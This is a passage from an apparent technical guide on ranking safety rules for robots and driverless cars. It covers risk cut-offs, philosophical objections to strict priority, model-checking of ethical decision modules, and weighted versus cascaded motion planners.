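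Lane keeping ranks below the collision rule, followed by traffic flow and comfort, which are unranked against each other. The car could choose any of the four motions without a change in this order. If a 0.1% chance of collision is acceptable, the car keeps its speed, because that breaks no other rule. Otherwise, it moves sideways if the lane-keeping cut-off allows a metre's deviation, and brakes to a stop if it doesn't. Under the worst-case measure, the car brakes gently if the collision cut-off is at least 175 but below 225. Such a cut-off allows hitting a pedestrian at 48 km/h but not at 54 km/h, and few people would approve it if it were expressed as those speeds.

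The model also omits oncoming traffic, so moving sideways looks free of collision risk. But Wongpiromsarn says the example was motivated by a crash in Romania in which a Tesla swerved to avoid a person in the road and hit an oncoming car.

The highway test in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* is closer to real driving. A simulated car merges between two others whose drivers may react promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The rules, in order of priority, cover collisions, how hard the rear car has to brake, a three-second gap, and comfort. The program found a merge that met the cut-offs for the first three rules but not the one for comfort.

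The cut-offs are looser than the names of the rules suggest. For collisions, the paper averages the worst 5% of 200 simulated scenarios, which is ten of them, and accepts an average overlap between the vehicles' outlines of 1.5 centimetres. A 15-centimetre overlap in one scenario would pass if the other 199 had none. The three-second rule is satisfied if the average shortfall in the worst tenth of scenarios is at most two seconds, so the average gap in those scenarios can be as short as one second. A one-in-a-thousand event also has an 82% chance of never appearing in 200 scenarios. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees do not yet account for this kind of sampling error.

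### Every cut-off is a judgement of acceptable risk

All four measures still require a decision about how much risk people should accept. That decision is explicit in a probability threshold but implicit in the scale used for expected violation. In the car example, under expected violation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hit at 54 km/h counts the same as the certainty of being nudged at 1.7 km/h. Tail risk requires choosing both a cut-off and how much of the tail to average.

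Even the worst case depends on someone's judgement about which scenarios to list. The separation formula's worst case, for example, does not include a person running at the robot. If the maker lists every conceivable event, almost every movement has an injury as its worst case, and the maker can no longer use the measure to distinguish a careful route from a careless one.

A cut-off also weakens the claim that no gain on a lower rule can outweigh a loss on a higher one, because the priority is strict only above the cut-off. If the cut-off for contact injury is one in a million per hour, the robot will accept a rise in risk from one in a billion to just under one in a million, almost a thousandfold, to save one second. A maker can reduce the problem by adding "less contact risk is better" as a new rule at the bottom of the ranking. The new rule would break ties, but Censi and colleagues showed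 that rules added there cannot reverse existing preferences, so it wouldn't outweigh the second saved.

The units of the cut-off also matter. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If the maker wants fewer than one injury per million hours and treats each decision as a separate risk, the limit per decision is about 3 in 100 billion. A seemingly strict limit of one in a million per decision could be 36,000 times too loose. An hourly limit avoids this problem and fits the way robot standards express failure rates. The maker should set it in advance for the whole fleet. If the robots shared a yearly allowance instead, a fleet that used it up by November would have to stop operating until January.

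The ranking can show which harms get priority once the risk is too high, but someone still has to set the cut-off for "too high". An assessor should therefore treat each cut-off as a claim about tolerable risk and ask for the same justification as for any other entry in the risk assessment.

### The continuity objection and its answers

Philosophers also raise the more basic objection that strict priority violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. In that theory, a rational chooser gives every outcome one number and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Smith explains the axiom in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. If $O_1$ is better than $O_2$, and $O_2$ is better than $O_3$, there must be some probability $p$ at which $O_2$ is exactly as good as a gamble with chance $p$ of $O_1$ and chance $1-p$ of $O_3$.

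If $O_1$ is a punctual delivery, $O_2$ a late one and $O_3$ an injured worker, continuity requires some small chance of injury at which a gamble between $O_1$ and $O_3$ is exactly as good as $O_2$. A strict ranking allows no such chance, because the gamble is worse than a late delivery if it carries any risk of injury and better if it carries none.

The axiom matters because it is one of those that allow a single finite number to represent the value of each outcome. An infinite penalty for injury is not a workable alternative. In Smith's example, a doctor must choose between three drugs that cure a fatal disease but may kill the patient. The risk of death is 20% with the first, 1% with the second and tiny with the third. Multiplying each risk by an infinite penalty gives all three drugs the same infinite expected penalty, so the doctor cannot use the theory to justify preferring the third.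 A robot programmer who gives injury an infinite weight has the same problem.

Defenders of strict priority can drop the continuity axiom and keep the others. Each outcome then gets a sequence of numbers. The theory averages each position in the sequence separately and compares the averages in order, using later ones only to break ties. The doctor now chooses the third drug. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies a similar approach to severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change. So a strict ranking can be consistent. Smith adds that continuity isn't obviously a requirement of reason, since many people think no minor benefit justifies risking a severe harm. But many of the same people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, knowing that the drive could kill someone, and a strict ranking would forbid that drive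 however bad the headache was.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. As Smith describes its approach, the chooser leaves outcomes below a probability threshold out of the model. Smith prefers to keep them in the model and ignore them only when comparing actions, because new evidence can make them matter. Suppose a robot estimates a 99% chance that an aisle is clear, a 0.99% chance that a worker there will step aside, and a 0.01% chance that a worker is trapped. With a threshold of 0.1%, it ignores the possibility that a worker is trapped. If a camera then shows that somebody is in the aisle, the chance that the person is trapped rises to 1%, but software that had deleted that possibility could not restore it.

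Ignoring small risks also makes the answer depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Smith imagines 10 million identical pills, one of them poisoned, and a threshold of one in 5 million. The chance of picking the poisoned pill is below the threshold, so giving a pill to a friend with a headache is acceptable. But if the model lists each pill as a separate outcome, all 10 million outcomes fall below the threshold and none are left to compare. A similar error could occur if a robot's software listed contact with each of 29 body regions separately. If each had a probability of 0.9 in a million and the threshold were one in a million, the software would ignore a total risk of 26 in a million. Smith's solution is to ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes rather than merely improbable ones. An assessor would find that hard to combine with standards that express reliability as failures per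 hour.

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) defends strict priority within ordinary expected utility theory. Smith describes one way to do this, in which each further minor harm counts for less, so that their total never reaches a fixed limit. Suppose all possible damage to crates adds up to at most 10 points and an injury counts 1,000. No amount of damage can then outweigh a certain injury, but the worst damage can outweigh a risk of injury below 1%. The cap satisfies continuity by introducing its own risk threshold, here 1%. Smith objects that it values different people's wellbeing differently, since the hundredth person's headache counts for almost nothing.

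Fully strict priority requires zero tolerance of risk, which would keep a robot from moving. Huemer would give up strict priority altogether, since a reason can be very weighty without being infinitely weighty. A chance $p$ of breaking a rule of weight $W$ would count as $p \times W$, which is close to how machinery safety combines severity with likelihood. For a robot, his proposal avoids a sudden change at a cut-off, while a threshold is something a maker can state in injuries per hour and defend.

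### Tests to run on a ranking before looking at the software

The maker can run these tests on a spreadsheet of invented and recorded situations. The assessor should ask for the results and the name of whoever approved each cut-off.

1. Count which rule decides. Score several thousand situations and record the rule that settled each one. If the first rule settles nearly all of them, the lower rules are decoration. If it settles none, its cut-off may be too loose, or the sample may contain too little danger.
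2. Look for circles. Check that each option gets its scores without reference to the other options. If any tolerance depends on the difference between two options, try x, y and z from the example above and then every set of three on a grid of scores.
3. Change the list. Shuffle the options, and add or remove ones that lose. The winner should stay the same.
4. Test around each cut-off. Move scores up and down by the known sensor error, and record where the choice changes and what harm could follow.
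5. Put two people in equal danger with only one within reach. Find out which rule or accident of programming decides between them, and replace it with a written principle.
6. Give every movement a one-in-a-billion chance of contact injury and standing still no chance at all. If the robot never moves, the ranking needs a cut-off.
7. Remove every acceptable option. The ranking should still prefer a 1% risk of injury to a 20% risk, which it cannot do with an infinite penalty.
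8. Divide things differently. Split one delivery into ten short movements, and one injury into 29 body regions. Neither change should make an unacceptable risk acceptable.
9. Multiply each cut-off by the number of decisions per hour, the hours per year and the size of the fleet. Compare the expected number of injuries with the level that the risk assessment calls tolerable.
10. Change the risk measure. Recalculate the winners by expected violation, worst case and tail risk, and have people who work near the robot review the situations in which the winners differ.

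## Proving that a decision module follows the ranking

A ranking that passes these tests on a spreadsheet can still be coded incorrectly. A programmer may type two rules in the wrong order or leave one out, and the robot will behave normally until the mistake affects a decision. Trials with a moving robot are a slow way to find such a mistake, because it may appear only in a situation nobody thought to stage. But the decision module is small enough for a model checker to go through every case on a complete list.

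The method has four steps:

1. Separate the decision module from the rest of the robot. Its inputs are the candidate actions and the results of comparing them on each rule, and its output is the action it picks.
2. Replace the sensors, the prediction software and the building with a generator that supplies every possible combination of inputs, however unlikely.
3. Write each priority as a property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what always or eventually happens.
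4. Have the model checker run the module on every combination and check the properties in every state it reaches.

For the third step, let $a \prec_k b$ mean that action $a$ breaks rule $k$ less badly than action $b$. The property for rule $k$ is then

$$\Box\big(\text{chosen}(a) \wedge b \prec_k a \;\Rightarrow\; a \prec_1 b \,\vee \dots \vee\, a \prec_{k-1} b\big)$$

The box means "always". If the module picks $a$ even though $b$ does better on rule $k$, then $a$ must do better than $b$ on some higher rule. No rule ranks above rule 1, so no option may do better on it than the chosen one. For the warehouse robot, the third property allows disobedience only if the more obedient option would have caused more contact injury or left someone in more danger.

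When these properties hold for every pair of options, any action the module picks is a best one in the lexicographic order. On the first rule where $a$ and $b$ differ, $b$ cannot do better, because the property would then require $a$ to do better on a higher rule, and the two tie on all the higher rules.

A strict ranking is an unusually easy case. Machine ethics in general has no agreed set of properties to prove. Dennis and Fisher have challenged researchers to approach the question more systematically.

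### Four actions and 65,536 combinations

In 2015 Dennis and colleagues applied this method to the software for a robot that tries to keep people out of a hole. The original program used a weighted sum, so they wrote a new one with an explicit order of priority that puts outcomes for humans before those for the robot. They tried the new program in a simple grid world, then checked it in isolation.

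The isolated program chooses among four abstract actions. Each action can result in any, all or none of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That gives $2^4 = 16$ possible sets of outcomes for one action and $16^4 = 65{,}536$ combinations for all four actions. The model checker explored every combination.

Dennis and colleagues describe two of the properties they proved:

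- If the program selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole, it predicts the same for all the other actions.
- If it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, each of the other actions puts a human in the hole, the robot in the hole or a human in a collision.

They proved similar properties for the other outcomes, and concluded that the program had the intended order of priorities.

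The second property is weaker than the ranking. Suppose two actions both cause a human collision, but one also puts the robot in the hole. The ranking favors the action that keeps the robot out of the hole. A faulty program that chose the other action would still satisfy the property, because the rejected action also involves a human collision. It would violate the general formula above, which requires the chosen action to be better for humans. The program that Dennis and colleagues verified does choose correctly in this case.

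The list of inputs also omits cases with more than one human collision, because each outcome is either present or absent. But the program adds up the scores for all the humans, and the paper's example scores are 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. Three collisions would score 12, so the program would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. This breaks the first property, although that property held in all 65,536 combinations. An exhaustive search covers only the cases that its generator can produce, so an assessor should review the generator as carefully as the formulas.

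### Asimov's laws on a walking robot

The 2015 proof covered a program written for the purpose. Bremner and colleagues went further and verified the decision module of a working robot. They describe it as the first controller of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. They used two small humanoid NAO robots, one playing the person and the other following Asimov's laws.

The module compares two tasks at a time using nested "if" statements. It first checks which task keeps the person further from danger. If neither is better, it checks which brings the robot closer to the place it has orders to reach, and then which keeps the robot further from danger. If the tasks still tie, the module picks the one with the shorter walk when the person is close to danger, because the robot might fall over on the way. Otherwise it picks the task that gives the robot more time to wait at the interception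 point, which leaves room for errors in its predictions.

Bremner and colleagues ran five kinds of trial in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena containing a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. They switched on the tie-breakers only in the last kind.

| Trial | "Person" | Robot's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, without an order | Goes to B |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, on the person's order | Goes to A |
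| Rescue | Walks towards A | B, without an order | Intercepts the person, then goes to B |
| Rescue against orders | Walks towards A | A, on the person's order | Intercepts the person, then goes to A |
| Rescue with tie-breakers | Walks towards A | B, without an order | Intercepts the person nearer to A, then goes to B |

In the first rescue, two of the three interception points kept the person at least 1.5 metres from A, so they tied on the first law. The robot chose the one further from A for its own safety. Its predictions of walking times were slightly wrong, and it arrived from the side instead of on the person's path, but the person still stopped.

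For the last trial, Bremner and colleagues reduced the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre so that the tie-breakers would work in such a small arena. Both points were now far enough from A for the robot as well, so the robot chose between them by waiting time and picked the other point. The order of the three laws was the same in both trials.

The trials show that the laws can control a physical robot, but they are weak evidence of reliability. The paper reports one representative run of each kind, without success rates. Four cameras tracked markers on the robots, so the robot did not have to find the "person" with its own sensors. The "person" walked at about 0.02 m/s, an eightieth of the 1.6 m/s that designers use to calculate separation distances.

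### From 43 seconds to three days

To check the module, Bremner and colleagues automatically translated its Python code into a model for Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker for programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and rules. The translation works only if programmers use a restricted style, with no loops or "if" statements in the part of a rule that carries out the choice.

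The generator supplies the model with only the result of each comparison, not the distances, because arbitrary numbers would make the search infinite or at least extremely large. For two tasks, each of the three laws has three possible results, including a tie. Each of the two tie-breakers always has a winner, and the person either is or is not close to danger, which gives $3^3 \times 2^2 \times 2 = 216$ combinations. The resulting model had 1,192 states, and checking the properties for the three laws took 43, 48 and 52 seconds on a desktop computer.

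Three tasks give three pairs to compare, and the count becomes $(3^3)^3 \times (2^3)^2 \times 2$, or about 2.5 million. Bremner and colleagues stopped this run after a week. This problem is called state explosion, in which a small addition to the inputs multiplies the number of states beyond what a computer can search.

Many of those combinations are impossible. If task 1 keeps the person further from danger than task 2 does, and task 2 keeps them further than task 3 does, then task 1 must also keep them further than task 3 does. Once Bremner and colleagues restricted the generator to combinations that satisfy this condition and a similar assumption about the overall comparison, the model had 1,708,076 states. The three checks then took about 64, 73 and 76 hours.

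A faster computer would not help for long. Going from two tasks to three multiplied the states by more than 1,400, even with the added assumptions. If a fourth task did the same, each check would take more than ten years at the speed of the three-task runs. Statistical model checking can handle larger models, but it samples the module's cases and could miss the one in which a rule is in the wrong place, which the exhaustive search is meant to find.

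A much faster solution is to check only lists of two tasks, which took less than a minute. Each of the properties for the three laws is about two tasks, and the module picks a task only if it beats each of the others in a one-to-one comparison. If a list of fifty tasks contained a violation, a list with only the chosen task and the one it wrongly beat would contain the same violation. The two-task check therefore covers lists of any length. The maker still has to show that the code compares every pair and that the result for one pair doesn't depend on the other tasks.

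This argument also closes a gap in the paper. Bremner and colleagues considered three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three tasks when a person is in danger. But in the first rescue trial the module compared five tasks, because objects A and B were still on the list.

### A module that chooses nothing

All the properties so far begin with "if the module picks this task", so a module that never picks anything satisfies all of them. The maker therefore also needs to prove that the module eventually picks one of the available tasks.

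Bremner and colleagues' first attempt to prove this failed quickly. Their unrestricted generator could produce circular comparisons, which leave no best task, so the module selects nothing. The model checker returned such a case as a counterexample. After they added the assumptions about consistent comparisons, the model checker verified the property in about three days.

The second result is weaker than it sounds because one of the added assumptions, that the overall comparison never goes round in a circle, already guarantees a best task. The three-day run therefore checked that the module finds the best task when there is one. The evidence that a best task always exists comes from the informal proofs in Bremner and colleagues' supplement. Those proofs assume that no two tasks ever have exactly the same distance or time, and removing this assumption was still future work. If two tasks had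 identical values throughout, the module would have no winner.

Three tasks are enough for this property too, as long as every pair has a winner. Suppose there were a longer circle, in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and so on back to $a$. If $c$ beats $a$, then $a$, $b$ and $c$ form a circle of three. If $a$ beats $c$, removing $b$ leaves a circle that is one task shorter. Repeating this step always ends in a circle of three, so a maker who has ruled out circles of three has ruled out all circles.

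The maker also has to decide what the robot does if the module selects nothing. A protective stop is the obvious choice, but it could leave the warehouse worker walking towards the edge of the loading bay.

### Formulas that do not match their descriptions

A model checker cannot detect that a formula doesn't mean what its writer intended. For example, the accepted manuscript of Bremner and colleagues' paper gives three properties both in words and as formulas, and two of the formulas don't match their descriptions.

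| Law | Description in words | Printed formula, if $\prec$ means "better than" |
|---|---|---|
| First | If the chosen task puts the person in significant danger, the other task puts them in more | The chosen task is never better for the person than the other task |
| Second | The chosen task may be worse for obedience only if it is better for the person | The same |
| Third | The chosen task may be worse for the robot's safety only if it is better for obedience or for the person | The chosen task may be worse for the person only if it is better for obedience or for the robot's safety |

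The printed formula for the first law would fail on a correct module, because it forbids the module from picking a task when that task is safer for the person. The paper reports a successful check, so the model checker probably ran a different formula.

The formula for the third law has the opposite problem. It swaps danger to the person with danger to the robot, so it applies only when the module picks a task that is worse for the person. A module that follows the first law never does that, so the formula is always true of it, even if it ignores the third law completely.

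The name of a belief is similarly mismatched. The printed properties for the three laws refer to "current_plan", while the module's printed rules create "current_task". If the files had the same mismatch, the module would never hold the belief that the properties mention, and all three properties would pass whatever the module did. Most likely, someone renamed plans as tasks while editing the paper.

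The definition that turns distances into comparisons is also reversed. According to the text, $t_1 \prec t_2$ means that task $t_1$ is preferable. Suppose $t_1$ leaves the person 0.8 metres from danger, $t_2$ leaves them 2 metres away, and the threshold is 1.5 metres. The printed definition gives $t_1 \prec t_2$, so the module would prefer the more dangerous task. The supplement uses the symbol as the text does, which contradicts the definition.

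These are probably errors in the manuscript and not in the robot, which did step between the person and the danger. The journal's final text may differ. Bremner and colleagues have put the verification files in a public archive, so an assessor could check which formulas the model checker ran. An assessor who relied on the manuscript alone would be approving properties that a correct module fails or that a faulty one passes.

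The reversed definition also exposes a more general weakness in this kind of proof. Suppose a programmer had copied it into the code that compares distances. Even correctly written properties would pass, because the generator supplies "task 1 is better for the person" as a fact, without any distances, and the module would use that fact correctly. The informal proofs about circles would still hold, because reversing an order cannot create a circle. Yet the robot would choose the tasks that left the person closest to danger. A test with two real distances would reveal the mistake.

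Two precautions would catch most of these errors. A second team can write the formulas independently, as with the violation measures. The maker can also deliberately break the module, for example by swapping two rules or deleting one, and confirm that the model checker reports a failure. Deleting the third law would have revealed the error in the printed third formula in about a minute, because the check would still have passed.

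### Rankings that change with the situation

Some makers will want the order to depend on circumstances. The warehouse robot might normally rank obeying staff above avoiding damage, but reverse the two while carrying irreplaceable medical supplies. The ranking is then fixed only within each context, and the proof has to cover the change from one context to another.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a program that applies an ethical policy when it selects a plan, and proved that it chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. An earlier prototype of the program controlled an unmanned aircraft. According to Bremner and colleagues, the 2016 system assumes that normal operation is already ethical and starts ethical reasoning only when something unexpected happens. It then compares newly generated plans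 using a set of principles whose priority depends on the context. The proof covered a hypothetical system in a specially designed language, so it is better evidence for the method than for any particular aircraft.

Checking extra contexts takes little work, since a second one only doubles the number of cases. Making sure that the robot applies the right ranking at the right time is harder.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, attaches a logical condition to each context. When the condition is true, the software changes the relevant values. In the paper's smart-home example, being able to see normally adds 10 points and using electricity subtracts 1. At night, being able to see adds nothing, so there is no longer a reason to keep the lights on. Two contexts that can apply at once must not give different values to the same thing. This design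 lets a model checker test whether every context respects the values that matter most to the people affected.

Their example uses weighted values. With a strict ranking, checking contexts in pairs can miss conflicts. One context might put rule A above rule B, another B above C, and a third C above A. Any two of these are compatible, but no ranking satisfies all three. The generator should therefore produce every set of contexts that can occur together, including the case where no context applies.

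A maker can start from the public code repository *mcapl/mcapl*, which contains the AJPF model checker, the context-switching system and software for verifying the type of Python program that Bremner and colleagues used.

### Proofs for any number of options

A theorem prover can avoid the list of cases altogether. Mermet, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, working with Gaële Simon, turns ordered moral rules into invariants, which are statements that must be true in every state. Each rule says that under some condition a variable must take one of a set of permitted values. The method then produces three kinds of invariant:

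- When the higher rule applies, the program obeys it.
- When the higher rule doesn't apply, the program obeys the lower one.
- When both apply and some value satisfies both, the program picks such a value.

In one example, a program must give a reason for turning down a meeting date, and it ranks not hurting people above not lying. The invariants require it to tell the truth if the reason is illness, but to tell a harmless lie if the reason is a date with the organiser's wife. The program can therefore lie only when the truth would hurt, as the ranking is meant to ensure.

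The proof consists of many small, independent parts, so it avoids searching every combination of states. Mermet also criticises the 2015 program by Dennis and colleagues for considering ethics only when choosing between actions, whereas an invariant applies to the program's behaviour throughout. But the paper works through only two rules at a time and restricts them to separate limits on separate variables.

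These invariants are also weaker than a ranking with violation measures, because they treat each rule only as kept or broken. In another of Mermet's examples, a car on an icy motorway has a caution rule that limits it to 30 km/h and a lower-ranked rule that requires at least 80 km/h out of respect for other drivers. No speed satisfies both, so the lower-ranked rule no longer applies and the car may travel at 30 km/h or at 5 km/h. Under a violation measure for that rule, 30 km/h would be better because it is closer to 80.

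For plain lexicographic order, the general proof uses the program from the warehouse example, which filters the options by each rule in turn. Let $a$ be an option that survives every rule and $b$ any other option. If $b$ also survives, the two tie on every rule. Otherwise, $b$ is eliminated at some rule $k$. Both options survived the rules above $k$, so they tie on those, and $a$ beats $b$ because it has the lower score on $k$. At least one option always survives, because any non-empty, finite list of numbers has a lowest one.

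This argument covers any number of rules and options, and any numerical scores, without a search. It also rules out the failure in which the module chooses nothing, except when the planner supplies an empty list. A theorem prover can check the argument.

The proof assumes ordinary numbers, but in most programming languages a failed calculation can return a special value called "not a number", which does not equal anything, even itself. If a faulty sensor produced this value, a filter that does not check for it could remove every option. The maker has to reject such values before the comparison or prove that the program follows the ranking even when they occur.

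### Choosing correctly from what the robot believes

Each of these proofs shows that the module picks an action the ranking permits, given the options on the list and the scores or comparisons it receives. Bremner and colleagues aim to show that a robot acts for the right reasons, and accept that nobody can show that it always does the right thing in an unpredictable world.

A robot can also make a series of correct choices that ends badly. Dennis and colleagues note that their program predicts the result of one action at a time, so it cannot detect that an action will leave it with only unethical options later. The warehouse robot might enter a narrow aisle because every rule scores zero for the next few seconds. Halfway along, a worker steps out in front of it while another is following close behind. Every action, including braking, now involves contact, and the module picks the one with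 the lowest injury score. The module has followed the ranking at every step, but the robot should have waited outside the aisle.

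## Proving that a motion planner follows the ranking

Unlike a decision module, which compares a short list of finished candidates, a motion planner has to choose from infinitely many possible motions. It uses numerical optimisation to search for the speeds and steering angles that give the lowest score. Most recent planners of this kind use model predictive control, which means they plan the next few seconds, carry out the first fraction of a second, then plan again from the new position. Nobody can check every possible motion, so a proof has to show that the score orders motions as the ranking requires and that the search finds the lowest score. Nearly all the recent research is about driverless cars.

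### A cascade or a weighted sum

Let $Z$ be the set of motions the robot can physically make, $V_i(z)$ the violation of rule $i$ by motion $z$, and $J(z)$ an ordinary cost such as time or energy. A cascade applies the ranking directly. It minimises the violation of the first rule, holds that value fixed, and minimises the next:

$$V_1^* = \min_{z \in Z} V_1(z), \qquad V_2^* = \min_{z \in Z} V_2(z) \ \text{ subject to } \ V_1(z) = V_1^*, \ \dots$$

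The last step minimises $J$ with every violation held at its lowest value. This applies the filter from the warehouse example to a continuous range of motions. With $L$ rules, the planner solves $L+1$ optimisation problems every time it plans, so the warehouse robot's four rules would require five.

A weighted sum needs only one:

$$\min_{z \in Z} \ J(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i V_i(z)$$

In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) timed the cascade and the weighted sum in a driving simulator. The median planning step took 10.85 seconds with the cascade and 1.14 seconds with the weighted sum. Both programs were unoptimised prototypes, and both were too slow for a car that replans ten times a second, which has only 0.1 seconds per step.

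Robot arms have used cascades for much longer, in a method called task-priority control. An arm with seven joints can hold its gripper still while its elbow moves, so the controller can give the gripper's position first priority and use the remaining freedom to keep the elbow away from a shelf. A companion paper, *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), notes that strict cascades for whole-body robot control run at kilohertz rates. Each problem is small because the controller only has to choose the next instant's joint movements. A planner that looks several seconds ahead and has to account for steering and moving people has much harder problems to solve.

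### Linear and squared penalties

A weighted sum can give exactly the ranked answer or only come close to it, depending on the shape of the penalty. Suppose a robot gains one point for every metre it moves forward, and a rule forbids it from crossing a line. Let $z$ be its position relative to the line, between −1 and 1 metre. The ranked answer is $z = 0$, where the robot has gone as far forward as it can without breaking the rule.

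With a linear penalty, the planner minimises

$$-z + w\max(0, z)$$

The robot gains 1 point and loses $w$ points for each metre it drives beyond the line. If $w$ is greater than 1, the best position is exactly $z = 0$, whether $w$ is 1.1 or 1,000. If $w$ is less than 1, the robot drives all the way to $z = 1$.

With a squared penalty, the planner minimises

$$-z + w\max(0, z)^2$$

Beyond the line, the slope of this function is $-1 + 2wz$, which is zero at $z = 1/(2w)$. A weight of 100 leaves the robot 0.005 metres over the line, and a weight of 10,000 still leaves it 0.00005 metres over. No finite weight brings the violation to zero, because a squared penalty is almost flat near the line, so a small enough step over it always lowers the function.

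Five millimetres over a painted line is probably harmless, and a maker could declare it as a tolerance. But the size of the violation also depends on how much the robot gains by breaking the rule. If the robot gained 20 points for each metre over the line, the linear penalty would need a weight above 20, and the squared penalty with a weight of 100 would leave the robot 10 centimetres over. In a real planner this rate of gain changes, so a weight large enough in one situation may be too small in the next.

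### When a weight reproduces the ranked answer

Hajieghrary and colleagues worked out exactly which weights give the ranked answer for a convex problem. In such a problem, any blend of two possible motions is also possible, and any local minimum of the violations or the cost is also a global minimum, so a search can't get stuck at a worse one.

Imagine plotting every possible motion as a point whose coordinates are its violations and its cost, then adding every point that is worse. For a convex problem these points fill a solid shape without dents. The weights set the tilt of a flat sheet that touches the shape where the weighted sum is lowest. A weight is right if the sheet touches at the ranked optimum, which means that every point in the shape, with violations $y_i$ and cost $t$, satisfies

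$$\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - V_i^*) + (t - J^*) \ge 0$$

where $J^*$ is the cost of the ranked optimum. If the penalties are linear and the limits are straight lines, the weights that pass this test form a region with flat sides. A computer can quickly check whether a given weight lies inside, and can find one near the middle with a known margin. This result is the weight certificate. On 1,000 random problems, Hajieghrary and colleagues found that its predictions matched direct solutions at every decisive test point.

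One of their examples has two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each between 0 and 10. The first rule is $z_1 + z_2 \le 8$, the second is $z_1 \le 3$, and the cost is $-2z_1 - z_2$. The ranked optimum is (3, 5), and any pair of weights above 1 gives it, so equal weights of 2 work. Weights of 100 and 0.5 give (8, 0), which breaks the second rule by 5, even though they look much more like a strict ranking. Making each weight much larger than the next one down, as is usually advised, does not help if the lowest weight is too small to outweigh the ordinary cost.

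For squared penalties, they proved that no finite weight reproduces the ranked optimum exactly if breaking the rule brings any gain. Near that optimum, the violation is about $\lambda/(2w)$, where $w$ is the weight and $\lambda$ is the rate of gain from breaking the rule. In the example with the line, $\lambda$ is 1.

They then used recorded drives to calculate weights for a rulebook with three tiers for safety, law and comfort. They obtained usable certificates for eleven of fourteen scenario classes. In nine of these, the three weights were equal or had a ratio of about 2:1:1, compared with the customary 100:10:1. The other two had ratios of 168:1:1 and 1503:1:1. In two classes, a wide range of weights would have worked, but the comfort weight had to be at least about 89, and the customary setting made it 10.

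In three of the nine classes, all the weights came out at 50 million, the middle of the range the program was allowed to search. Many weights would have worked there, so the equality has no special meaning and isn't a reason for makers to switch to equal weights. It is still a useful warning to assessors that weights that rise steeply with rank are not evidence of a strict ranking.

### How long a certificate lasts

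A certificate applies to one planning problem, and a moving car faces a new problem at every step. Hajieghrary and colleagues sampled each drive every 2.5 seconds, and no single weight worked for all the samples in any of the fourteen classes. The typical certificate lasted one sampling interval, and a weight calculated at one moment was valid at another in 85 of 219 comparisons.

They also recorded one drive behind a slow vehicle in 0.1-second steps. Only 9 of 82 certificates were still valid at the next step, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. This is probably because the set of limits restricting the plan keeps changing, for example when another car comes within range or the brakes reach their maximum. In the two classes where this set stayed the same, the certificates were valid at every sample.

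Recalculating the certificate at every step would require solving the cascade first, which would defeat the purpose of using weights. Hajieghrary and colleagues tried a monitor that needs less computation. It compares the tiers the current plan satisfies with those recorded when they calculated the weight, and switches to the cascade if they differ. The monitor detected 55% of lapses and raised a false alarm in 17% of cases without a lapse. It detected all 16 lapses in the class where the car was changing lanes to the left, but none of the 16 in the class with the slow vehicle ahead. The planner used the cascade on 35% of steps, above the 20% ceiling set in advance.

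The certificate also applies only to a simplified problem. Steering is not convex, so the planner replaces the car's equations with straight-line approximations around its previous plan. A proof about the weight does not cover the error in that approximation.

### Following the ranking at every step

Hajieghrary and colleagues found that an exact cascade followed the ranking better than a planner that put all the rules in a single tier. The cascade did better in 12 of 16 benchmark scenarios, just enough for statistical significance (p = 0.038). The single-tier planner's car overlapped another vehicle in seven scenarios. The cascade removed the overlap in six of these and greatly reduced it in the seventh, but caused a small one in another scenario. Comfort violations rose nearly sevenfold with the cascade, as expected when comfort ranks last.

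Over a whole drive, however, the cascade was not the best planner. In a second set of tests, it had 28 episodes of vehicle overlap, compared with 16 or 17 for the planners that used weights alone. The planner with the monitor beat it by the ranking in nine of eleven scenarios. Hajieghrary and colleagues call this result exploratory because it missed the threshold they had corrected for multiple comparisons. They suggest that the cascade did worse because it is greedy, finding the best plan for the next three seconds without considering where that leaves the car afterwards. The warehouse robot that enters a narrow aisle and then has no harmless option makes the same kind of mistake. Proving that a planner's choice is optimal under the ranking at every step therefore does not prove that the whole drive will be.

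All five researchers work for TORC Robotics, an independent subsidiary of Daimler Truck. They tested a research prototype, and only in simulation. They state in a disclaimer that "safety" is only the name of a priority tier, not a guarantee that the car avoids collisions or a claim that it complies with any safety standard. An assessor who finds a "safety tier" in a maker's planner should check whether the maker means anything more by it.

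### A fast planner that only leans towards the ranking

Some makers will give up exactness for speed. The companion paper describes a controller that sorts nine families of driving rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Each tier has a slack, an amount by which the plan may exceed the tier's limits, and the controller penalises the squares of the slacks with weights of $10^8$, $10^5$, $10^2$ and 1. Squared penalties made the solver more reliable. Hajieghrary and colleagues call the result a priority bias and not a strict ranking, since a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small loss of safety.

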